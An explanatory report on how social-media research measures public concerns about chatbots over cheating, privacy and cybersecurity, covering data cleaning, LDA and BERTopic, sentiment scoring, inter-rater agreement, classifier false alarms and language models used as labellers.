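# Public concerns about generative AI on social media: education, privacy and cybersecurity

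## Chatbots and the three recurring concerns

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Most people encounter it as a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers typed or spoken requests. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since then, researchers have collected millions of posts from Twitter (now X), Reddit and YouTube to learn what people think of chatbots. Much of this material is enthusiasm or idle chatter, but three worries recur: that students will cheat, that private information will be exposed, and that criminals will use chatbots to attack or defraud people.

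### What happens to a message

A chatbot uses a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write, summarise and code. The model is only one part of the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, gives the example of OpenAI's products, in which GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, filters, web access and other applications.

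In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI explains how a model predicts the next word, using the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned …". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. After training on a great many sentences, it assigns high probabilities to "right", "around" and "back". Training works by adjusting the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, when its predictions are wrong. Since several endings are plausible, the program chooses among them with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A second stage of training rewards replies that people prefer, or that a computer can check, as in mathematics. The resulting replies are fluent, but fluent text is easier to produce than true text, as a panel of 40 experts pointed out in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International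 Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and users often mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has had a rash since he started a new blood-pressure tablet, and asks whether the drug is to blame. His message goes to computers run by OpenAI or its contractors, in the United States or elsewhere, which store it. Software around the model may screen the text for harmful requests. It may also add earlier parts of the conversation, notes that ChatGPT has kept from previous chats (OpenAI calls them memories), or a web page. The model receives all this as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and generates its reply one token at a time. Some models generate intermediate steps first. The model's weights do not change during this process, so it has not yet learned anything from the man. The reply appears on his screen and the exchange is saved in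 his chat history.

A user's conversation stays in his account until he deletes it. OpenAI promises to erase it within 30 days of deletion, unless the company must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from his account. Meanwhile, a limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors may open it to investigate abuse or a security incident, help him with a fault, handle a legal matter, or improve the models. The company asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want someone to review.

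OpenAI may use conversations from people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans to train later models unless they turn off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", according to *What if I want to keep my history on*. Turning it off protects only new conversations. *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' material unless they agree.

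If the rash conversation does go into training, OpenAI first takes steps to reduce the personal information in it, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights. OpenAI's claim that its models keep no copies of the text they learn from is a little too strong. In the same account, the company describes removing duplicate passages to lower the risk that a model will repeat training data, and researchers say a model has memorised a passage when it stores it closely enough to reproduce it. The man's complaint can therefore remain as a record on a server, which a person can read and a company can delete, and possibly also as a trace in the weights, which is much harder to find or remove.

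### A student, a patient and a fraudster

The man with the rash illustrates the privacy concern. The chatbot may well have given him a useful answer, but people fear that somebody he never meant to tell will later read the record, or that a model will repeat part of it to a stranger. Health is the natural example because so many people ask chatbots about it. In February 2026, 20% of American adults said they use chatbots for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and the United Nations panel cites an estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness.

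One example of cheating is a sixteen-year-old who asks a chatbot for 800 words on the causes of the First World War and hands them in as her own. People worry that this harms both her classmates, whose honest work competes with hers for marks, and the student herself, who has skipped work meant to teach her something. Neither harm requires a system failure or the exposure of private information. A school could prevent the first harm by having students write every essay under supervision, but they could still rely on chatbots for everything else.

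The cybersecurity concern is that criminals will use chatbots for phishing, which means impersonating someone trusted in order to steal passwords, data or money. A criminal might ask for a short, polite message from a well-known bank that warns a customer of a suspicious payment and asks her to confirm her password on a linked page. Victims may never have used a chatbot themselves. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but a bank warning is an ordinary piece of writing, and a request for one need not mention fraud. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. In East Africa, for instance, a scam might use mobile-money services and be written in a local language.

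The cybersecurity concern covers phishing, its simplest example, as well as attacks on computer systems and on chatbots themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but says systematic data on how common and serious they are remains limited.

### From a million users to a billion

In *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected English-language tweets containing the word "ChatGPT" from 5 to 7 December 2022, when the program was a week old. They had 10,732 tweets after removing retweets and duplicates. They sorted these into nine groups with a topic model, a method for grouping texts without a preset list of subjects, then read 100 tweets from each group and labelled their tone. Tweets about entertainment were 92% positive. Those about education were 52% positive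 and 32% negative, the largest negative share of the nine groups. One user expected students to turn in confident essays "yet they learn nothing".

A hundred tweets per group is a small sample, and the people who wrote them were not typical. Where users gave an occupation, the most common were software workers, academics and students, which probably helps explain why coursework came up early. The larger studies that followed still found a broadly similar overall mood. Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, used software to classify 334,808 tweets from the first ten weeks as neutral (52%), positive (30%) or negative (18%). When they checked 40 of the labels by hand, nine were wrong, mostly because the software had labelled neutral tweets as positive or negative. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, followed the discussion until June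 2023 and also found it neutral to positive, with the negative share falling.

Only a minority of posts in these early collections expressed worry, but the worry has persisted. *Academic discourse on ChatGPT in social sciences* reviews earlier studies of Twitter, Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo, and finds unease about privacy, data security and academic integrity alongside the excitement. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the main Reddit forum on ChatGPT, finds that privacy worries have grown as a share of the discussion, while other ethical and legal worries have shrunk.

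The audience for chatbots has changed even more than the conversation about them. Haque and colleagues wrote about ChatGPT when it had just passed one million users. Pew's survey of 5,119 American adults, carried out from 17 to 23 February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them every day. ChatGPT is the most used at 44%, up from 18% in 2023, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot and 6% for Claude. Pew changed the wording of its questions between these surveys, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but the new wording is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT's share more than doubled. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%).

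According to the UN panel, more than a billion people worldwide use conversational AI each week. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and has since passed a billion active users. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, the company reports more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over half the population uses AI in some countries, but the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. English-language tweets from December 2022 are therefore a good record of what enthusiastic early users thought, but they don't reliably show what a billion people think now. Despite wider use, Pew's respondents lean negative about how AI will affect society.

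### Topics, concerns and harms

The claims that many people post about cheating, that many people worry about it, and that many students cheat each need their own evidence. A topic is a group of words or posts that software has found to belong together, and it need not express any worry. A concern is a worry, stated in a post or a survey answer, that chatbots cause or may cause a particular harm. A harm is the actual damage, such as a student being unable to write, a diagnosis reaching an employer, or a bank account being emptied.

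In *ChatGPT in education*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected tweets about ChatGPT and education from December 2022 to March 2023 and kept the 16,011 original tweets that their software classed as negative. A topic model divided these tweets into 200 groups. Two of the researchers then discussed each group, looking at its keywords and some of its tweets, and assigned it to one of nine categories, such as academic integrity, effects on learning, or security and privacy. They needed a "miscellaneous" category for groups that matched the search terms but had nothing to do with education.

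Even within the useful categories, a negative tone can reflect very different things. One group centred on the news that ChatGPT had failed India's civil service exam, which is bad for ChatGPT's reputation but harms nobody. In another, a user complained that the service was full when they needed help with homework. Sentiment software classes that complaint as negative, along with a teacher's alarm about cheating, even though the user wants more access to the chatbot and the teacher presumably wants less.

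Public concern about chatbots can overstate or understate the harm they cause. People may express a lot of worry about a rare problem, particularly in the week it makes the news. They can also be harmed without connecting it to a chatbot. Someone who types her password into a fake bank page can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the message, and a patient may never find out who read his conversation with a chatbot. Counting posts measures concern, but finding out about harm requires people with access to information the posters don't have.

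### What experts can and cannot assess

Expert assessments of risk take different forms, which deserve different amounts of trust. In an opinion survey, specialists report what they believe or expect. A survey can cover questions that nobody can yet measure, such as how chatbots will affect schools in twenty years, but the answers are only beliefs, and a respondent may know little about the question.

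The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This is strong evidence of what such systems can do, but it doesn't show how often attackers use them to break into systems, and defenders can use the same skill to find and repair vulnerabilities first. Much of the evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks comes from security analyses by AI companies, which see what happens on their own services and choose what to publish. The UN panel makes a similar complaint about safety tests, which are largely carried out by the companies whose products are being tested.

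Official reports gather surveys and measurements and weigh them. The UN General Assembly created its panel, with members from every region, to do this in 2025. Such reports are the most carefully considered of the three, and usually the slowest, but they share the weaknesses of their sources. For example, the UN qualifies its figure for health conversations with the word "reportedly". The panel's members also broadly agree, but no member is expected to endorse every point.

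An expert on one of these concerns is not necessarily an expert on the others. An AI researcher can test whether a model reproduces passages from its training data but may never have marked a school essay. A teacher who knows a pupil's earlier writing can be rightly suspicious when it changes, but cannot see into a company's servers. A privacy lawyer can advise on whether OpenAI may keep a deleted conversation for a court case, but has no special insight into whether a thief will get hold of it. A security official sees reports of attacks, mostly of attacks that somebody noticed. To interpret a headline about "experts" being calmer or more alarmed than the public about chatbots, readers first need to know which of these people the survey asked.

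## How researchers find concerns in millions of posts

No research team can read several hundred thousand tweets, so software does most of the sorting and people check samples of its work. A typical study collects posts that contain a keyword, removes bots and duplicates, and uses a topic model to group the rest. Other software scores the tone of each post, and the researchers name the groups. They make choices at every step, and each choice can make a concern look bigger or smaller. Koonchanok and colleagues, who found a neutral to positive mood on Twitter, describe their choices in enough detail to follow.

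### Collecting and cleaning

Their tweets came from Kaggle, a data-sharing website where a contributor had been collecting tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT since 5 December 2022. The version they used ran to 10 June 2023 and held 462,980 tweets. A hashtag is easy to search for, but the search misses a father who writes "school says my son's essay is AI" without one. It also picks up advertisers who add popular hashtags to their posts. Longer keyword lists find more relevant posts but also more irrelevant ones. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, compiled 118 expressions and still warn that people on a ChatGPT forum often share generated stories and poems that contain such words by chance.

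*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* studies a whole forum instead of searching for keywords. Its researchers dropped deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which left 137,154 posts. This approach covers a narrower population, since it includes only people who care enough about ChatGPT to post on a forum devoted to it, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

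Koonchanok and colleagues removed about a third of their tweets during cleaning, which left 314,645. They deleted exact copies, as well as near-copies that they found with MinHash, a technique that compares short numerical fingerprints of texts. They also removed the 1% of users who posted most, whom they treated as bots, and used keywords to filter out sales and cryptocurrency advertisements. These rules are reasonable but imprecise. They would remove a teacher who tweeted about ChatGPT all day and keep a bot that posted once a week. If hundreds of people paste the same warning about privacy, removing duplicates leaves a single tweet, although hundreds may have meant it.

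Cleaning the data can also change the overall mood researchers measure. Leiter and colleagues classed 52% of early tweets as neutral. Koonchanok and colleagues got 46%, and suspect the figures differ because they removed bots and near-copies more strictly.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in a paper of that name. Haque and colleagues used it on their first-week tweets. LDA treats each post as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of all the words in the vocabulary with a probability attached to each. It assumes that a writer produces every word in two moves, by drawing a topic from the post's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic's list. Nobody writes like this, of course, but the assumption yields a simple formula:

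p(word | post) = sum over all topics of p(topic | post) × p(word | topic)

Here p(topic | post) is the share of the post that belongs to a topic, and p(word | topic) is how often the word appears in that topic. Suppose a post is 70% about school and 30% about security. If "cheat" makes up 2% of the words in the school topic and 0.1% of the words in the security topic, the chance that a given word in the post is "cheat" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, or about 1.4%.

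Researchers see only the words, so the software has to infer the topics from them. It adjusts the topic shares and the word lists until they make the actual posts as probable as it can. (The "Dirichlet" in the name is the probability distribution from which the model draws each post's mixture of topics.) Words that often appear in the same posts, such as "exam", "essay" and "cheat", end up with high probabilities in the same topic. The researcher must choose the number of topics in advance. With ten topics, cheating may be included in a general topic about schools, while with fifty it may have its own.

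LDA ignores the order of words, so it treats "the teacher accused the student" and "the student accused the teacher" as the same post. "I'm not worried about privacy" contains the words "worried" and "privacy", just as a post expressing real worry would. Blei and colleagues say in a footnote that they make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in representing probabilities over words. The researcher decides whether to call one of these word lists a public concern.

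### BERTopic and the 101 topics

Koonchanok and colleagues used a newer method, which Grootendorst (2022) presented in *BERTopic* and which starts from meaning instead of word counts. A language model turns each tweet into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "My kid's homework was done by a robot" and "students are handing in AI essays" share no words, but their numbers should be similar. Because distances between very long lists of numbers are all much alike, the software shortens the lists before it looks for clusters of tweets. Each cluster becomes a topic, and tweets outside the clusters are treated as outliers and get no topic.

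Only then does the software look for words to describe each group. It pools the tweets in a group as if they were one text and gives each word a weight:

weight = (times the word occurs in the group) × log(1 + A ÷ times it occurs in all groups)

Suppose the average number of words per group, A, is 10,000, and "homework" occurs 300 times in one group and 400 times overall. Its weight in that group is 300 × log(1 + 10,000/400), or about 977. If "people" also occurs 300 times in the group but 20,000 times overall, its weight is 300 × log(1 + 10,000/20,000), or about 122. So "homework" describes the group better than "people" does, though both words are equally common in it.

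LDA can assign one post partly to several topics, but BERTopic, as Koonchanok and colleagues used it, assigns each tweet to one topic or none. A tweet about a student who pasted a classmate's medical records into ChatGPT could count towards education or privacy, but not both.

They got 101 topics, and 48.89% of the tweets fitted none of them. They could have pushed these outliers into the nearest topic, but they preferred to keep the groups clean. The biggest group, with 22,836 tweets, was about ChatGPT in general ("ChatGPT knows it best!"), and they set it aside because it told them little about particular uses. These are the six largest of the remaining hundred:

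| Topic | Tweets | Share of all 314,645 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 7,994 | 2.5% |
| Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) | 7,207 | 2.3% |
| Search engines | 6,817 | 2.2% |
| OpenAI | 6,105 | 1.9% |
| Marketing | 5,726 | 1.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 5,139 | 1.6% |

Education ranks first, with one tweet in forty. Its lead over Cybersecurity is 2,855 tweets, while more than 150,000 tweets have no topic. Those outliers could include many more tweets about schools or hardly any, so the order is fragile, though not meaningless.

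### What a label covers

Most readers of a study will see only the title of each topic. Koonchanok and colleagues named each topic after the most frequent term in its list of words. Other teams look at the top words, read some of the posts and agree on a title.

The example tweet for Cybersecurity reads "ChatGPT is a threat to privacy." This is a worry about privacy rather than criminals, and the two call for different remedies. The group is named after its most frequent term. If that term had been "privacy", the same 5,139 tweets would have made privacy the sixth most discussed topic, and cybersecurity would have dropped out of the headline. The group also leaves out some tweets about privacy. In April 2023 the largest topic was Italy, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT over data protection and was lifting the ban that month. Some tweets about the period's biggest privacy story are therefore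 counted under Italy, and readers cannot tell from the published ranking how many tweets were about privacy.

The education group has a similar problem. Its sample tweet says that teachers are using ChatGPT more than students, which isn't an accusation of cheating. The group also has more positive tweets than negative ones, so its total of 7,994 tweets is not a count of worries about cheating.

The monthly rankings changed a lot. Education was in the top five every month but came first only in January 2023. Cybersecurity first entered the top five in March, at fourth, then rose to second in April and fell to fifth in May and June. Bard and Bing entered in February, when Google announced Bard and Microsoft announced that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing.

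The ranking of concerns also depends on which professions are tweeting. The team identified an occupation for 60% of the tweets by matching words in users' profiles against lists of job titles. Cybersecurity was the top topic among people in computing and mathematics, and engineers were the only other group with it in their top five. Education came first among academics, educators and students. People in business and finance tweeted most about cryptocurrency, even after the team had filtered out advertisements. Judging by their profiles, students wrote just 3,444 of the tweets, or about 1%.

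### When a "concern" is a request for help

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built their own topic model for *What are Public Concerns about ChatGPT?* and ran it on 57,724 tweets and 18,258 user queries to ChatGPT that a public website had collected.

Their model is a neural network that learns to turn a post's words into a mixture of topics. During training, the software makes two slightly altered copies of each post by picking five of its least important words and randomly raising, lowering or deleting their weights. Training penalizes the network for giving the two copies different topics, since a small change in wording shouldn't change the subject. It also penalizes the network if it gives all posts the same topics or if two topics duplicate each other. A final penalty keeps the mixtures close to the Dirichlet distribution that LDA also uses.

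One of the resulting "concerns" is "Student Cheating with ChatGPT". Its ten words are "school, pass, exam, medical, assignment, assessment, cheat, classroom, student, teach". "Medical" probably comes from tweets about ChatGPT passing medical exams, which are about the program's abilities rather than student cheating. Another "concern", from the queries, is "Solving Programming Puzzles using ChatGPT". Its example comes from a user who has hit an out-of-memory error and wants working code. Others cover translation into French, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the growth in ChatGPT's users.

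The people in these examples may not be worried about chatbots. The person with the memory error is worried about a computer and has turned to ChatGPT for help. Wang and colleagues use "concern" to mean anything that occupies people, which is a legitimate sense of the word, but readers who take the title at face value will expect a list of fears.

### Do the topics make sense?

Wang and colleagues judge their model better than eleven others, including LDA and BERTopic, largely because its topics have higher coherence. Coherence measures whether a topic's top words tend to occur near each other in some large body of text. The usual version, normalised pointwise mutual information or NPMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

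NPMI = log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b)

If "exam" and "cheat" each occur in 1% of passages, they would occur together by chance in 0.01%. If they actually occur together in 0.1%, that is ten times as often as chance predicts, and the formula gives 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33 (using base-10 logarithms, though any base gives the same score). A score of 1 means the words always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Software calculates the score for every pair among a topic's top words and combines the results.

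On the tweets, Wang and colleagues' model scored 0.040, LDA 0.027 and BERTopic 0.020. All these scores are close to zero, and the team ran no test with human readers. The lack of a human test matters in light of *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021), in which people rated topics directly and did a task called word intrusion. Readers see some of a topic's top words plus one from elsewhere, and try to pick out the word that doesn't belong. "Casualties" is easy to spot among "painting", "paintings", "painter", "literary" and "poems", but if a topic's words have little in common, readers can only guess.

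One neural model clearly beat LDA and a second neural model on NPMI, an automated measure of topic coherence. Human judgments were mixed. That model did better when people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a topic, but LDA did better when people rated the topics. Even the best automated measures found a significant difference between sets of topics about a fifth of the time when human readers found none. One reason is that coherence measures give high scores to obscure words that tend to appear together, such as the jargon of stock listings.

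Human readers can also misjudge topics. Only 23% of them found the intruder word in a topic from *New York Times* property listings, which included "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", although the topic describes a real kind of article. Grootendorst, who also tested BERTopic with coherence scores, calls such scores only an indication, since users may disagree about whether a topic makes sense. Coherence also does not show that a topic contains a concern, since a list of Docker commands can be perfectly coherent.

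### Scoring the tone

Researchers usually add sentiment analysis to separate worried posts from the rest. Koonchanok and colleagues tested three programs on 1,000 tweets they had labelled by hand. VADER looks up words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms and applies rules for features such as negation and emojis. Twitter-roBERTa and XLM-T are language models trained on tweets already labelled by tone. The team measured each program's recall, which is the share of positive, neutral or negative tweets it identified correctly, and averaged it over the three categories. Random guessing scored 32.8%, VADER at best 51.0%, Twitter-roBERTa 65.9% and XLM-T 67.6%.

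The researchers chose XLM-T, which still misclassified about one tweet in three. It classed 35.28% of tweets as positive, 45.79% as neutral and 18.92% as negative. (The discussion at the end of their paper gives 8.92% negative, which must be a misprint, as the shares would then add up to only about 90%.) On the hand-labelled tweets, XLM-T found too few negatives and too many positives, so the actual share of negative tweets was probably higher. The decline in negative tweets, from 21.75% in December to 13.94% in June, is more reliable than either figure alone, provided that XLM-T made the same kinds of mistake throughout.

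Even a perfect measure of a post's tone would not show what its writer thinks of chatbots. *Stance Detection* (2023) distinguishes sentiment, which is emotional tone, from stance, which is how someone would answer a proposition. Its example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has a happy tone but a stance against Trump. Similarly, "So glad our school has finally banned ChatGPT" is a cheerful tweet from someone with a concern. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) makes the same distinction for posts about a war and notes that researchers have to name the target of a stance in advance. A researcher studying chatbots might ask whether the writer is for or against students using them for homework.

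### How far readers agree

All these checks treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about posts too, even when their agreement rate is high. Suppose two readers each mark ten of the same 100 posts as voicing a concern, but only five posts are marked by both. They agree on 90 posts, including 85 that neither marked. Two people who each marked ten posts at random would agree on about 82, because most posts would get no mark from either (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82).

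Cohen's kappa allows for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for the two readers is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The readers' 90% agreement is much less impressive than it looks, because they agreed on only five of the fifteen posts that either of them marked.

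Kappa can be low for a rare concern even when the readers agree about most posts. If each reader had marked 50 posts, 45 of them the same, they would still agree about 90 of the 100 posts, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an adjusted kappa beside the ordinary one because one label dominated its data. With two labels, the adjusted figure is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it is 0.80 in both cases. The raw counts are also useful, because the adjusted figure doesn't show how rarely the readers agreed that a post expressed a concern.

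Sorting posts into many topics is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about them. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported a kappa of just 0.38 for agreement between two people who checked the topics of Reddit posts. Koonchanok and colleagues give no kappa for their 1,000 hand-labelled tweets, so it is unclear how well a second person would have done on the test where XLM-T scored 67.6%.

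### False alarms

When a concern is rare, even a good classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort posts into categories) can flag more posts wrongly than correctly. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts voice a concern about privacy. The classifier catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000, which is 990 posts. Of the 1,790 posts it flags, 55% are therefore mistakes. A paper could still truthfully report that the classifier put 98.8% of all the posts in the right category.

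The same program would look very accurate on a balanced test. Given 1,000 posts with a concern and 1,000 without, it would flag 800 correctly and ten wrongly, so about 1% of its flags would be mistakes. Researchers often train and test on samples rich in the posts they are looking for, because a random sample would contain so few. Ali and colleagues, for instance, built their classifier on a sample in which 17.4% of posts concerned security or privacy, and it then flagged 1.2% of the whole forum.

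A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the total. Subtracting the 1% false alarm rate from the 1.79% of posts flagged leaves 0.79%. Dividing that by 79%, the difference between the 80% catch rate and the false alarm rate, gives the true share, 1%. The correction doesn't identify which of the 1,790 flagged posts are mistakes, so a researcher who wants to quote them or sort them into types still has to read them.

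The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. Suppose that the following month a popular film about hackers prompts many jokes about stolen passwords, and false alarms double to 2%. The classifier now flags 2,780 posts, and concern seems to have risen by more than half, though the number of worried people hasn't changed. Correcting with last month's rates exaggerates the rise further, giving an estimate of 2.25% when the true figure is 1%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes the general problem: researchers measure a classifier's behaviour on a hand-labelled sample, extend it to the rest of the data, and must state which properties they assume are stable between the two.

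### Language models as readers

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to read posts. A researcher can describe a concern in ordinary words, ask whether each post expresses it, and get hundreds of thousands of answers without first training a classifier. Researchers can also ask whether the writer fears a particular harm, rather than which words occur together or whether the tone is sad.

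*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* combines the old approach with the new. Software first looked for 128 recurring features in the embeddings of the posts, allowing each post up to four. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then described each feature. The researchers dropped 42 that were too general, too rare or off topic. The model checked each post for each remaining feature three times, and the researchers used the majority result. A post can therefore count towards both therapy and privacy, which was not possible with BERTopic in Koonchanok and colleagues' study. "Privacy concerns" is also a separate feature from cybersecurity.

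Systematic error remains a risk. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses, such as whether one group's texts contain more of some theme than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. In most of these errors, the models' labels failed to show a real difference. The team also found that a dishonest researcher could choose among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions to get a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

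A model can get the overall share of a category right while mislabeling many individual posts. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label tweets. One of them, Zephyr, correctly put hate speech at 43.0% of the sample, but only because its errors canceled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. On tweets about abortion, all three models understated opposition because they labeled too many firm opinions as neutral. The true share opposed was 67.5%, but with plain instructions the models' estimates ranged from 27.9% to 43.9%. A model that made the same error on posts about chatbots would understate public concern.

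These were small models, and most of those that Baumann and colleagues tested are now old. Progress since then has reduced some errors but not removed them. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) gave current Claude models comments from news sites and asked which were toxic. Human raters labelled 7.6% toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a smaller sample, 27%. Much of the excess came from the word "you". Haiku classed "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more.

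An error like this can distort trends as well as inflate totals. Replies deep in a conversation address other people more often, so by Haiku's labels conversations grow more toxic as they go on, while by the human labels they become slightly less so. Yue and Vance studied toxicity, and the same models may not make the same mistake about worries. But posts about privacy often give advice ("you should never tell it your real name"), and a labeller that reacts to this phrasing could find a difference in concern between forums or years when only the way people address each other differs. A high kappa would not rule this out. When Yue and Vance set the models to flag as many comments as the human raters had, the two models that agreed best with the raters also distorted the toxicity trend most.

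Researchers can address this by having people label some of the posts. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone led to false discoveries about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and machine labels without correcting for the machine's errors. But if a concern is rare, 100 random posts may contain only one example, and 1,000 may contain ten. Yue and Vance therefore use the language model to help choose which comments people label, favouring those that matter most to the result and are hardest to predict. They record each comment's chance of selection so they can correct for the uneven sample. In their tests, 1,000 human labels were enough to show that Haiku's rising trend was false.

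## How common the concerns are and what makes them rise

Estimates of the share of online talk about chatbots that is worried or hostile range from about 1% to 70%. The low figure is the share of posts on one Reddit forum that deal with security or privacy, and the high figure is the share of YouTube comments that a program classed as negative. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted, and the rest from where and when they looked.

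### About one post in eighty

Ali and colleagues produced the low figure from the posts made between December 2022 and July 2024 on r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit forum about chatbots. After they removed deleted posts, duplicates and bots, they had about 2.5 million posts, made up of some 180,000 that opened a discussion and 2.35 million comments.

Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 posts by hand to train a classifier, half with at least one of their security and privacy keywords and half with none. The two agreed well (a kappa of 0.82) and counted only 209 of the posts as relevant. The classifier then flagged 30,240 posts by 18,851 people, or 1.2% of all posts on the forum.

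The true share could be a little higher or lower. On the hand-labelled posts, 83% of the classifier's flags were correct and it found 81% of the relevant posts, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the irrelevant ones. Its rate of wrong flags must have been lower on the forum, where it flagged only 1.2% of all posts. The hand-labelled posts were probably harder to classify because so many of them contained words like "steal" or "access". The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the total.

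A relevant post also need not express a worry. Ali and colleagues describe four attitudes among the users who posted. Cautious users delete their chats or remove names from what they paste in, and inquisitive users ask others how the settings work. Resigned users think they lost their privacy long ago. Dismissive users have no patience with the subject ("Who cares if they have your data?"), and some complain that European privacy law delays new features. Posts from all four groups count towards the 1.2%, so the figure measures how often users discuss the topic, whether or not they are worried.

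Two researchers read the posts in batches until new ones stopped adding new kinds of concern, which happened at 440 posts, and identified six themes. The language model GPT-4o then labelled all 30,240 posts. The team checked 100 of them at random and found that 98.5% of the labels were right.

| Theme | Share of the 30,240 posts | Example of a worry |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 43.7% | An employee pastes confidential business plans into a chatbot |
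| Security | 28.9% | A bug or a break-in exposes stored conversations |
| Data use | 22.5% | The company trains models on chats or sells them to advertisers |
| Transparency and control | 11.1% | The setting that stops training is hard to find |
| Legal compliance | 9.6% | A doctor enters patients' records |
| Retention | 9.5% | A deleted chat stays on the company's servers |

The shares add up to 125.3% because one post can have several labels. For example, someone who asks in one post whether OpenAI keeps the medical notes she pasted in and trains on them has raised collection, retention and use. Adding rows can therefore count the same post more than once. The share of posts about collection or use is between 43.7%, if every post about use also mentions collection, and 66.2%, if none does.

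Privacy is the main concern in the table. The security concerns are mostly about the safety of the chatbot itself, the apps that companies build on it, and the code it writes. The researchers' keyword list doesn't include "phishing" or "scam", and no theme covers criminals who use a chatbot against other people. The study is therefore a good guide to what users fear for their own data but a poor one to fear of fraud.

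Ali and colleagues compared the worries with the companies' documentation and earlier research. They found that the fear of insecure code was justified, and that OpenAI had already fixed some of the problems people complained about. They found no support for the belief that chatbots read a phone's GPS location without permission.

### Why other studies find much more

For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues also studied Reddit but asked a broader question. They examined 230,576 posts that mentioned generative AI, written in 39 forums between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025, to see whether each expressed trust or distrust. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on the system and distrust as active suspicion, not simply a lack of trust.

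Five paid online workers read each of 2,690 posts, and the team kept the 2,227 on which at least three workers agreed. GPT-5.1 then labelled the full collection, with 31% of posts labelled as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both.

The 26% is about twenty times the share that Ali and colleagues found for security and privacy, mainly because distrust includes ordinary complaints about the service. In one example post, a user says that GPT-4 has suddenly stopped following instructions. Among posts expressing distrust, 88% involved unreliability and 66% incompetence. Opaqueness, or a lack of openness about how a company uses data, came up in 38%, and malevolence in 16%. These shares are probably too high because the team chose its labeling software by a generous standard, which accepted a label as correct if even one of the five workers had picked it.

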